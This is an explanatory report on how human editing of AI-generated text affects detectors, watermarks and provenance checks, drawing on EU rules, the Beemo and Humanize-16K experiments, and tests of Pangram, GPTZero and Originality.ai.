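# Human editing of AI-generated text and what it does to detection and provenance

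## How the origin of a text is established, and what editing changes

Post-editing means the changes a person makes to an AI-generated text before using it. The term comes from translation, where people have corrected machine output for decades. Now that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are in general use, people also post-edit school essays, news items and fiction. They may fix an error, cut a paragraph or rewrite the whole text. Schools, publishers and regulators want to know where texts come from, but most methods for finding out depend on traces that editors disturb, often without meaning to.

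### Who asks, and who edits

The statistician Tewari (2025) writes in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good...* that teachers want to know whether an essay reflects the student's own understanding, and consumers want to know whether a person wrote the advertisement they are seeing. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites research that England's higher education regulator published in November 2026. The research, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students, found that students take a significant proportion of assessments unsupervised and can use AI to complete many of them to a high standard while engaging little with the subject.

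Publishers want to know a text's origin because they buy manuscripts on the understanding that the author wrote them, and because the law in some places now obliges them to know. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark what their systems generate in a form that machines can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under the Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* spells out these duties.

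Most people edit AI drafts for the reasons they edit anything. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, observe that users revise machine text to suit their needs, and that some do it to escape detection. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* lists revision guidance and editing among the ways AI can support a student's learning. The EU rule rewards editorial work. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the Commission's guidelines count only a deliberate examination of the substance as human review. This must include at least fact-checking, and running a spell-checker is not enough. A newsroom that reviews its AI drafts properly will therefore change some of them, which may weaken the mark that the same law requires the provider to insert. An honest correction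 and an attempt at disguise can produce the same text, so the text alone is a poor guide to why somebody edited it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Anyone can examine a text's wording, and an AI detector is software that judges from the wording alone whether AI wrote the text. Tewari describes two designs. In one, developers train a model on many examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. In the other, they measure how probable a language model finds the exact sequence of words; an unusually high probability suggests that the model produced it. Neither design needs the writer's cooperation, and a trained detector doesn't need the AI company's either, which largely explains why schools turned to detectors first. But the result is only an inference. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection software, points out that a copied paragraph has a source and a date, whereas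 a detector's score comes with no evidence that a hearing could inspect. Editing changes the habits of phrasing and the predictable word choices that both designs rely on. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, concludes from earlier research that human editing harms detection more than switching to a different AI model does.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's word choices. Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at many points several next tokens would work equally well. A secret key influences which one the model picks, and anyone who holds the key can later test a passage for the pattern. Others can therefore use a watermark only if the provider inserts it and lets them test for it. Providers differ on both. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announces a watermark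 for future Claude models worldwide, with a detection service to follow. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words* (2026), OpenAI chose to turn its watermark on by default only in the EU and to open the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The French company Mistral published its own method in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on the day the EU's transition period ended.

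When a person replaces a word in watermarked text, the watermark's key has no part in choosing the new word. The key works together with the few words before each choice, so the replacement also disrupts the test at the next few positions. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a rewrite of every word to remove it.

A provider can also check a text's origin by storing everything its model writes and comparing the questioned text with that store. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describing a 2023 proposal for this kind of log search, judge that it can be quite reliable even against strong paraphrase. The search does not depend on any pattern in the word choices. Editing matters only as far as it makes the text less similar to the stored original, and after a few corrections the two are still very similar. Only the provider can run the search, and it can find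 only its own model's output, so a school that doesn't know which chatbot a student used would have to ask every company in turn.

A text's origin can also be established from records that are attached to it or that document its writing. A signed record is information about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. It works only if the provider attaches it and every later program preserves it. Anthropic attaches signed records to image files that Claude produces, but ordinary text is poorly suited to them. The EU code accepts a watermark as the only mark on free-form text because, PPC Land reports, such text cannot carry the attached information. A paragraph copied out of a chat window loses any signed record even if nobody edits it.

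A writing record consists of drafts, version history or keystroke logs that show how a text was written. The writer must work in software that keeps a history and be willing to share it. Goldbach wants universities to rely on this kind of evidence and to assess how students develop and defend their work. Each edit adds to the record, so if a student spent three hours reworking an AI draft, the record would show those changes and when the draft was inserted.

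### Degrees of editing

The edit share is the proportion of a text that somebody changed. Take a sentence of twenty words such as a chatbot might write, followed by two revisions:

- Unedited: *The new library has become an important meeting place for local residents, offering free classes, quiet rooms and weekly events.*
- Lightly edited: *The new library has become a popular meeting place for local residents, offering free classes, quiet rooms and weekly talks.*
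- Paraphrased: *People who live nearby now gather at the recently opened library, where they can take courses at no cost, find a silent corner or come along to something every week.*

The light edit replaces three of the twenty words, counting the article, so the edit share is 15% by words. It is 100% by sentences, because the text has only one sentence. Researchers use both measures and several others, so percentages from different studies can't be meaningfully compared until the reader knows what each team counted.

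From here on, light editing means changing up to about a fifth of the words and leaving the sentences and their order mostly as they were. Heavy editing changes half of the words or more. In a typical case of heavy editing, *Triospect*, a 2026 detection study, had five annotators revise 250 AI-generated texts and required them to modify more than 50% of the content. Plenty of real editing falls between light and heavy and has no settled name. A paraphrase rewrites a whole passage in other words with the same meaning, and a person or a machine can produce it. In the library example, only "the" and "library" survive the paraphrase. A log search might still connect the two versions by their meaning, but hardly any of the original word choices remain for a watermark test to find.

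(No test would say much about a single sentence in any case. By the usual rule of thumb, which Rijo gives as three-quarters of a word per token, twenty words come to about 27 tokens. The EU code treats anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, as very short text and exempts it from watermarking.)

A mixed text contains both human and AI contributions, such as a student's essay that a chatbot has polished or a chatbot's essay that a student has corrected. Neither fits a test that offers only two answers, human or AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) explains that a lightly edited text can be counted either as AI text or as human text with some assistance. If a detector flags it, the flag is correct on the first reading and a false accusation on the second, so error rates calculated on the two readings are not comparable. Watermarks do not resolve this ambiguity,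 since Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. Some newer tools try to estimate the amount of AI editing word by word. *MixDetect* (2026) presents one, but warns that its estimates should not be the sole basis for a judgment about authorship or misconduct.

### How often a test is wrong

A detector usually gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which texts are flagged as AI. The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the true positive rate is the share of AI texts correctly flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so one means little without the other. Rijo gives both for OpenAI's watermark, reporting that at a target false positive rate of 1% the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages.

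Researchers also summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods but can mislead anyone who has to act on a flag. Suppose the scores of human texts and of AI texts each follow a bell curve of the same width. A detector that catches 95% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate then has an AUROC above 0.99. If editing pushes the curves together until the AUROC is 0.90, the detector catches only about 30% of AI texts at the same false positive rate.

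As a hypothetical example using those two catch rates, a school collects 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, or 9. If the cheating students submit the AI text unedited, the detector catches 95% of it. If they all edit it first, the detector catches 30%.

| | AI essays unedited | AI essays edited |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 30 |
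| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9 |
| All flagged essays | 104 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 23% |
| AI essays among the unflagged | 5 of 896 | 70 of 961 |

The nine innocent students are in the same position in both columns. Nobody edited their essays, and the detector scores them exactly as before. But most of the guilty have left the flagged group, so a teacher who opens a flagged essay now has nearly one chance in four of facing an innocent writer, where it used to be one in eleven or twelve. In general, if AI wrote a share *p* of the texts, the false positive rate is *f* and the true positive rate is *t*, then

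$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + t\,p}$$

Editing lowers *t* but doesn't change *f*, so innocent students make up a larger share of those under suspicion. A school could lower the threshold to catch more of the edited essays, but that raises *f*, so the number of innocent students under suspicion rises too.

When Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, it estimated how many assessments the tool might wrongly flag. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, notes that the university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024, and that even a false positive rate of 1%, the low end of what Turnitin claims, would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This estimate assumes that humans wrote every assessment. If AI had written a tenth of them, the figure would fall only to about 1,340.

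The 1% false positive rate is the least reliable number in such calculations, because it depends on the human texts used to measure it. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. That test is weak evidence about current products, but it shows how much the rate can vary with the writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also notes that studies of edited text take their human comparison texts from people who wrote with no brief, mandatory sections or required length, which is not how students write essays.

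The harm a wrong flag does depends on what other evidence a school requires before it acts. Davis reports that between 2023 and 2025 a third of Washington State's hearing-board cases over AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. The university does not accept a detector result as the only evidence in a case. The law firm Steptoe describes *Newby v. Adelphi University*, in which a professor relied on a Turnitin score of 100%, the university held a misconduct hearing, and the student sued with some success.

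## Two experiments in which paid editors revised AI text

Two research teams paid people to revise AI drafts, ran detectors on the results and reached opposite findings. Both relied on detectors that score a text by the probabilities a language model assigns to its words. In Beemo, a 2024 collection, the detector Binoculars lost most of its ability to tell AI drafts from human writing once an expert had revised them. In Humanize-16K, from June 2026, a similar detector still recognised the drafts that people had revised and failed mainly on those that software had rewritten.

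### What a probability-based detector calculates

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest detector goes by the name of log probability. It takes the logarithm of the probability of each token that the text really contains, and averages over the text:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

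Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A high average (one close to zero) counts as a sign of AI. The scoring model need not be the one that wrote the text, and researchers mostly use small open models such as Falcon-7B.

The trouble with a plain average is that some subjects are more predictable than others. A person who writes out the rules of chess will use highly probable words, and a chatbot describing an imaginary animal will use less probable ones. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by subtracting, at each position, the average log probability that the model would expect if it chose the token itself. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, write this difference as

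$$\ell_t=\log p_t(x_t)-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that the model could have chosen. The detector adds up the differences and divides by the spread that their sum would have if the model had picked every token. Binoculars makes a similar correction with two related models. It compares the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are on average under one model, with how improbable the other model's predictions are at the same positions.

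In the library sentence above, an editor changed "weekly events" to "weekly talks". If the model gives "events" a probability of 0.6, "workshops" 0.3 and "talks" 0.1, the expected log probability is −0.90. "Events" has a log probability of −0.51 and scores +0.39, while "talks" has −2.30 and scores −1.40, so the edit moves the score at this position about 1.8 towards the human side. It also affects the scores of the words that follow, because the model now predicts them from text containing "talks".

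In a text of 200 tokens, a single swap of the size just described moves the average $\ell_t$ by less than 0.01. On unedited texts from HART, the benchmark of *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025), Tang and colleagues found that $\ell_t$ is on average 0.32 higher in AI texts than in human ones. Forty such swaps would move the average by 0.36, enough to erase that difference, while changing only a fifth of the tokens. But an editor has no particular reason to pick the less probable word each time. If the new words are only as improbable as human writers' words usually are, changing a fifth of the tokens closes about a fifth of the gap. Whether light editing ruins a detector's score or leaves it nearly intact therefore depends on what editors do, and can't be determined by arithmetic alone.

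### Beemo

For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) took 2,187 prompts from a dataset that included human-written answers. The prompts asked for free writing, summaries, rewrites and answers to questions, and ten open models from 2023 and 2024 answered them. Then 25 annotators, all native English speakers with experience correcting AI output, revised the AI answers, and two lead editors checked every submission. The annotators checked facts, cut repetitions and stock openings, fixed awkward phrasing and could add a personal touch. Their guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each text and instructed them to skip answers that needed no changes or too many.

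On average, the annotators changed about 70% of the text, as measured by software that compares two versions of a text. Some said afterwards that the recommended range was hard to keep to and that rewriting whole sections often worked better than repairing parts. One annotator turned a 40-word answer about a restaurant chain's values into a single 13-word sentence. For comparison, the team had two AI models edit the same drafts under three instructions. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 80% of the text and GPT-4o about 60%.

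The table gives the AUROC of five of the 33 detector set-ups the team tried. Each figure measures how well a set-up separates AI drafts, unedited or edited, from the answers people wrote to the same prompts. MAGE and AIGC MPU are trained detectors.

| Detector | Unedited AI | Edited by experts | Edited by Llama 3.1 | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.839 | 0.612 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
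| Log probability, scored with Qwen2-7B | 0.878 | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| Log probability, scored with GPT2-XL | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| MAGE | 0.737 | 0.641 | 0.678 | 0.654 |
| AIGC MPU | 0.705 | 0.507 | 0.572 | 0.627 |

Binoculars' accuracy fell almost to chance on the experts' versions but dropped little on the versions that AI had edited, likely because an AI editor replaces probable words with other probable words. The contrast between human and AI editors is much smaller for the other detectors, though, and MAGE did nearly as badly on GPT-4o's edits as on the experts'. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, expert editing closed about 71% of the gap between AI and human scores for Binoculars, but only about 34% for log probability with Qwen2-7B, a cruder method. Log probability may have held up better partly because the AI answers had predictable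 content, which according to the editors survived even extensive rewriting.

Binoculars performed poorly on these texts even before editing. On the same bell-curve assumption, its AUROC of 0.839 means that it would catch about 18% of unedited AI answers at a false positive rate of 1%. After expert editing, it would catch about 3%.

### Humanize-16K and Triospect

Humanize-16K, the dataset that accompanies *Triospect*, contains 8,000 human texts and 8,000 AI texts, made up of student essays, introductions to computer science papers, stories and news articles. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the AI texts, of which 4,000 were left unchanged and 4,000 were rewritten. People revised the 250 mentioned earlier, changing more than half of each. Commercial rewriting tools revised 765, and language models rewrote the rest.

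The five human editors came from an annotation company and were all native speakers of Chinese. Three had professional expertise in English and two had a background in computer science. Under a fixed scheme, they split their changes equally between replacing words with synonyms, altering sentence structure and reordering the argument. They had to keep the meaning, and another annotator checked a tenth of the results.

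Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.913 on the untouched AI texts and 0.627 on the rewritten ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of AI texts it caught fell from 81% to 31%. *Triospect* attributes most of this drop to commercial rewriting tools. It reports that human editing had a much smaller effect, but it shows that result in a chart and describes it only as "high accuracy".

The make-up of the collection supports the claim about software. People produced only one in sixteen of the rewritten texts, so even if Fast-DetectGPT had ranked all of those below every human-written text, the worst possible outcome, its AUROC on the automatic rewrites alone could not have exceeded 0.67. The evidence on human editing is weaker. The team used half of the collection for calibration, which leaves roughly 125 human-edited texts for the test, all from the same five people.

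Triospect is also the name of the team's remedy. It rests on the observation that rewriting usually changes how a text is worded (its expression) much more than the ideas in it (its content). Detection takes three steps:

1. A small language model produces two variants of the text. One restates the content in plain, uniform prose. The other keeps the style and sentence patterns but replaces the subject matter. In the paper's example, a story about Jane and a lost puppy becomes a one-sentence summary in one variant and a story about Alex and a kitten in the other.
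2. An existing detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, scores the original and both variants. The three scores, written together as $x$, place the text in a three-dimensional space.
3. The program compares that position with where known human and AI texts lie. It describes each group by a bell-shaped cloud, with density $\rho_H$ for human texts and $\rho_M$ for AI texts, and calculates

$$p(\text{AI}\mid x)=\frac{\rho_M(x)}{\lambda\,\rho_H(x)+\rho_M(x)}$$

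The factor $\lambda$ is the number of human texts expected for every AI text. In the hypothetical school with 900 human essays and 100 AI essays, $\lambda$ would be 9.

With Fast-DetectGPT as the underlying detector, this raised the AUROC on rewritten texts from 0.627 to 0.850. At a false positive rate of 1%, Triospect caught 44% of them. Most of the gain comes from the content variant. Over the whole collection, the original and content scores together give an AUROC of 0.898, and adding the expression score raises it to 0.901. Raidar, an older detector that has a language model rewrite a text several times and examines how similar the versions are, had a higher AUROC on the rewritten texts (0.911) but caught slightly fewer of them at the 1% rate.

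The content variant helps even though a language model writes it for human and AI texts alike. *Triospect* argues that this is because human texts contain more specific and vivid ideas, and the difference shows up in the words of even a plain restatement. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *Beyond the Final Actor*. They counted how often clauses in HART's texts elaborate on one another, state a cause, attribute a claim to someone and so on. By this measure, the rewritten AI texts were closer to the AI drafts (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical) than to the human texts (0.86). But HART's rewritten texts mix the work of people, tools and models, so the figures don't show how much of this structure survives editing by people alone.

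Triospect did not improve detection when words in AI texts were swapped for synonyms, as they are in many light edits. In the synonym test from RAID, an older benchmark that alters AI texts in various ways, Binoculars alone made 108 mistakes, all of them AI texts that it missed. Triospect combined with Binoculars made 118, including 19 human texts wrongly flagged. Swapping synonyms changes neither the content nor the sentence patterns, so the three scores rise and fall together and the extra two add mostly noise.

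### Why the results differ

The share of text edited is an unlikely explanation, because editors changed more than half of the typical text in both experiments. The Humanize-16K finding also doesn't look like an accident of one small sample. Tang and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on the HART drafts that people had rewritten, and at a false positive rate of 5% it caught 80% of them. It caught only 39% of all HART's rewritten AI drafts, whether a person or a machine had rewritten them. Triospect and HART come from the same group, however, so the results may agree because the editors received similar instructions.

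The most obvious difference between the experiments is those instructions. Artemova and colleagues asked for text that sounded human. Their annotators removed habits typical of AI writing, corrected facts and shortened the average answer from 216 tokens to 184. The Humanize-16K editors had to meet a quota of synonyms, altered sentences and reordering, and were not free to change what the text said. Those rules could easily leave much of the AI's phrasing in place. The instructions are a plausible explanation, but neither team tried both sets on the same drafts.

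The editors' first language may matter too. Goldbach's example of detectors that wrongly flagged essays by non-native speakers suggests that such writers tend to choose words a model finds probable. If so, replacements by native Chinese speakers would lower an AI draft's score less than replacements by native English speakers. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native speakers, found that a detector based on log probability wrongly flagged more than 99% of the texts before editing. Professional editing didn't help. Among texts that editors had changed by more than 20%, the false positive rate went from 99.6% to 99.8% for a detector based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. Human editing evidently doesn't always make a text score as more human. Detectors trained on edited text may be less sensitive to this. *MixDetect* gave human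 drafts and their human revisions nearly the same average score, about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Length explains part of the gap. Beemo's answers are often short, while the texts in Humanize-16K average from 148 words for news to 410 for paper introductions. Longer texts give a detector more tokens to add up. Tang and colleagues found that their detector caught 40% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 5% when given the first 64 tokens, and 80% when given 256. Within Beemo, Binoculars did best on open-ended writing, where the edited answers averaged 278 tokens. But its AUROC there still fell from 0.936 to 0.762 after expert editing, so length can't explain the whole gap.

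The AI editors also had different jobs. In Beemo they were supposed to polish a draft, and Binoculars still had an AUROC of about 0.8 on the edited texts. In Humanize-16K, software rewrote texts to disguise them, and Binoculars' AUROC dropped from 0.916 to 0.629. Neither experiment shows whether human editing generally makes detection harder than automatic rewriting does.

All these figures are for text from AI models that are now old, and the choice of model can affect detection more than any editing. On unedited text from GEN, a newer benchmark whose generators include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, Tang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.464 for Binoculars and 0.470 for Fast-DetectGPT, both worse than guessing. Their own detector, which compares each token's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the token before, reached 0.942. But it caught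 69% of the HART drafts that people had rewritten, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 80%.

### The missing test of light editing

Neither experiment isolates light editing. Editors for Humanize-16K had to change more than half of each text. Beemo includes some lightly edited answers, and Artemova and colleagues sorted their results by edit share, but they did so when measuring how well detectors separate edited AI text from unedited AI text. The AUROC was lowest at small edit shares, from which they conclude that moderate editing can confuse detectors. But a low AUROC in this comparison means that lightly edited text still scores like the AI draft it came from, so a detector that could catch the draft would probably catch the edited version too.

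A third collection, LAMP, records smaller and more natural edits. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to improve 1,057 AI paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, averaging 205 words. The writers had no target to meet and made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. About three-quarters of the edits replaced a phrase, and the rest were mostly deletions. The most common reasons were awkward word choice (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and cliché (17%). Phrases such as "a mix of fear and" were much more common in the AI paragraphs than in published human ones, and the writers edited 54% of them.

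How much a text changes also depends on who edits it. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. Eight edits to 205 words may be light or heavy editing, depending on whether each changes a word or a sentence.

*MixDetect* later ran its detector on both LAMP and Beemo, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing light editing. The detector averages its word-by-word estimates of AI editing into a score for the text. On LAMP, the writers' edits lowered the score in 78% or 97% of cases, depending on how the team had trained the detector. On Beemo, edits lowered it in only 67% or 70% of cases, so about three times in ten even extensive expert editing didn't make the text look less like AI to the detector. Larger edits brought larger drops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. In LAMP,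 the score fell by 0.31 in the passages the writers had edited, and by 0.11 even in those they had left alone.

These results suggest that a light edit costs a detector less than a heavy one. They don't say how many lightly edited AI texts a detector would still flag at a fixed false positive rate, which is what a school would need to know. (Tests of commercial detectors, the subject of the next section, come somewhat closer.)

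*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) is a theoretical paper that models an altered AI text as a mixture, in which each word comes from the AI model with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from another source, such as an editor, with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the mixture can have exactly the same word probabilities as a human writer, and then no test of the wording can tell the two apart.

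The library sentence shows how this can happen. The model chose "events" with probability 0.6. Suppose a human writer would choose it with probability 0.45. If an editor overrides the model a quarter of the time and never picks "events", the word appears with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, the same as in the human's writing. With fewer changes, "events" still appears too often, and a detector can find the excess given enough text. Editors fixing a draft don't choose words to match these frequencies, so this threshold describes the worst case for a detector. In the study's controlled experiments, passages of human text replaced parts of AI texts, which differs from correcting individual words.

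## Commercial detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Most of the detectors in the Beemo and Humanize-16K experiments were research software. Schools and publishers are more likely to pay for a service such as Turnitin, Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. In independent tests, the best of these made very few mistakes on text that was wholly human or plainly AI. They were far less consistent on AI text that imitated a particular author, had been rewritten by software, or was mixed with human writing.

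### How a trained classifier works

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled human and AI texts, whereas Binoculars applies a fixed formula. Pangram's developers have an AI model write a counterpart to each human text on the same subject, so the network can't use subject to tell them apart. They also find human texts that the network still mistakes for AI and train it on those. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Pangram reports that repeating this step pushes its false positive rate towards zero. Epoch AI also describes Originality.ai as a trained classifier. GPTZero, by contrast, relies on how improbable a text's words are and how much that varies across the text.

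Anyone with the scoring model can calculate how replacing "events" with "talks" changes a probability-based detector's score, but finding out how an edit affects a trained classifier's score requires submitting the edited text.

### What "Mixed" means

Pangram and GPTZero have a third verdict besides human and AI. Both call it "Mixed", but they arrive at it differently.

Pangram splits a document into segments, labels each one as human, AI-generated or AI-assisted, and grades the amount of assistance. A sample result in *Inference API*, Pangram's guide for programmers, has seven AI-generated segments, two AI-assisted segments and one human segment. The verdict is "Mixed", under the headline "AI Detected".

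The labels are least reliable for short stretches. Pangram puts the resolution of version 3.1 at about 75 words, and a shorter human passage surrounded by AI text may be labeled AI-assisted. Most post-editing corrections are only a few words long. Suppose a student changes 150 words (25%) of a 600-word chatbot essay. If she replaces two whole paragraphs with her own, Pangram has a fair chance of finding two human segments. If she spreads the 150 words across the essay in short phrases, every segment still contains mostly AI wording, and the verdict may well be simply "AI".

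GPTZero calculates the probabilities that a whole document is human-written, AI-generated or mixed. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* points out that these are not proportions of the text. A 60% probability of "mixed" does not mean that AI wrote 60% of the essay.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) put articles that Pangram labeled "Possibly AI" or "Likely AI" into its "Mixed" group. That group therefore includes articles that Pangram could not classify with confidence, as well as articles written partly by humans and partly by AI.

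### Error rates by length

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the three services on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and four matching sets of AI texts. About half of the human texts were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one set of 1,992 texts on the same topics and of similar length. Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of its old GPT-2 model. It flagged about 90% or more of the human texts at every fixed threshold they tried, so it is of no practical use here.

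For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas then picked the threshold at which the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of human texts wrongly flagged at that threshold. The second is the percentage of AI texts missed, averaged over the four models.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
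| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 1.7 / 1.0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 2.2 / 3.3 |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 2.4 | 0 / 0.7 |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 |

All three detectors do worse on reviews than on long texts, and results get worse below 50 words. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4 and GPTZero missed 44%, but there were probably only nine such items, judging by the percentages. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the very short texts.

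These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they then counted the errors. A school has no labelled set of its own students' essays to choose thresholds with. The best thresholds were also strange. On a scale from 0 to 1, Originality.ai's was 0.003 for novels, while Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels.

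A fixed threshold of 0.5 for everything is closer to what a user without such data would do. At that setting, Pangram wrongly flagged no human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed up to 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1%, but it missed 16% of the texts by GPT-4.1 and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. It could still tell the two kinds of text apart. Its AUROC on Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts was 0.9999, which means it scored nearly every AI excerpt higher than nearly every human one, but many of the AI excerpts still scored below 0.5.

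### The policy cap

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%. The institution then runs each detector on texts that it knows to be human and finds the threshold that keeps false positives within the cap. It can then compare detectors by how much AI text each one misses at its own threshold. Using the same false positive rate makes the comparison fair, since a score of 0.8 from one company may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

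The table gives the share of AI texts missed under three caps, from the easiest of the four models to the hardest.

| Cap on wrong flags | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 100% | 0.8–23% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0–0.8% |

GPTZero went from missing almost nothing to missing everything because it could only get its false positive rate below 0.5% by flagging nothing. The rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which means that about 14 of the 1,992 human texts scored above 0.9.

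The strictest cap tested, 0.01%, allows one wrong flag in 10,000 human texts. A corpus of 1,992 texts is too small to show whether a detector meets that cap, because even one wrong flag, which is what Pangram made, gives a rate of 0.05%.

A policy cap on false positives still holds when students edit their AI drafts, because editing lowers only the share of AI texts caught. But the cap depends on which human texts are used to set the threshold. Jabarian and Imas had no student essays in their corpus, and a threshold that keeps false positives under the cap for novels and restaurant reviews may not do so for essays by second-language writers.

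For schools, Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives, partly because detectors are then unlikely to flag students who used AI only to fix grammar. However, a strict cap also lets more edited AI drafts go undetected.

### Newer models and imitated styles

Epoch AI tested newer models, using the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 authors with substantial work from before 2022, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced two passages for every author. One prompt included five of the author's passages and asked for a new one in the same style. The other was only a short request for a text on the same topic. This produced 297 AI passages of each kind.

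| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific passages among those missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 wrong flags were on fiction, where it flagged nearly one human passage in ten. The other two detectors made no errors in 495 passages, a good result that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% by the usual statistical rule. That limit should be a little higher because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the passages are not fully independent. A university that caps wrong flags at 0.5% couldn't be certain from this test alone that either detector met its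 limit.

Imitation caused nearly all the misses, mostly in scientific writing. The detectors caught almost every scientific passage written from a plain prompt, so the genre alone doesn't explain the misses. They missed more when the model had real papers by one author to imitate. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, but only one of Gemini's 33 stories.

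Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses because a single model had written each AI passage in full. These verdicts made up 12 of Pangram's 30 misses on imitations and 6 of GPTZero's 32. Counting them as detections lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. It adds no false positives in this test, because neither detector labeled any human passage "Mixed".

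For post-edited text, by contrast, "Mixed" can be the correct verdict. Whether it should count against the writer then depends on the school's or publisher's rule. A correct "Mixed" verdict is evidence of a breach if the rule forbids any use of AI, but it is only weak evidence if the rule allows AI help with wording.

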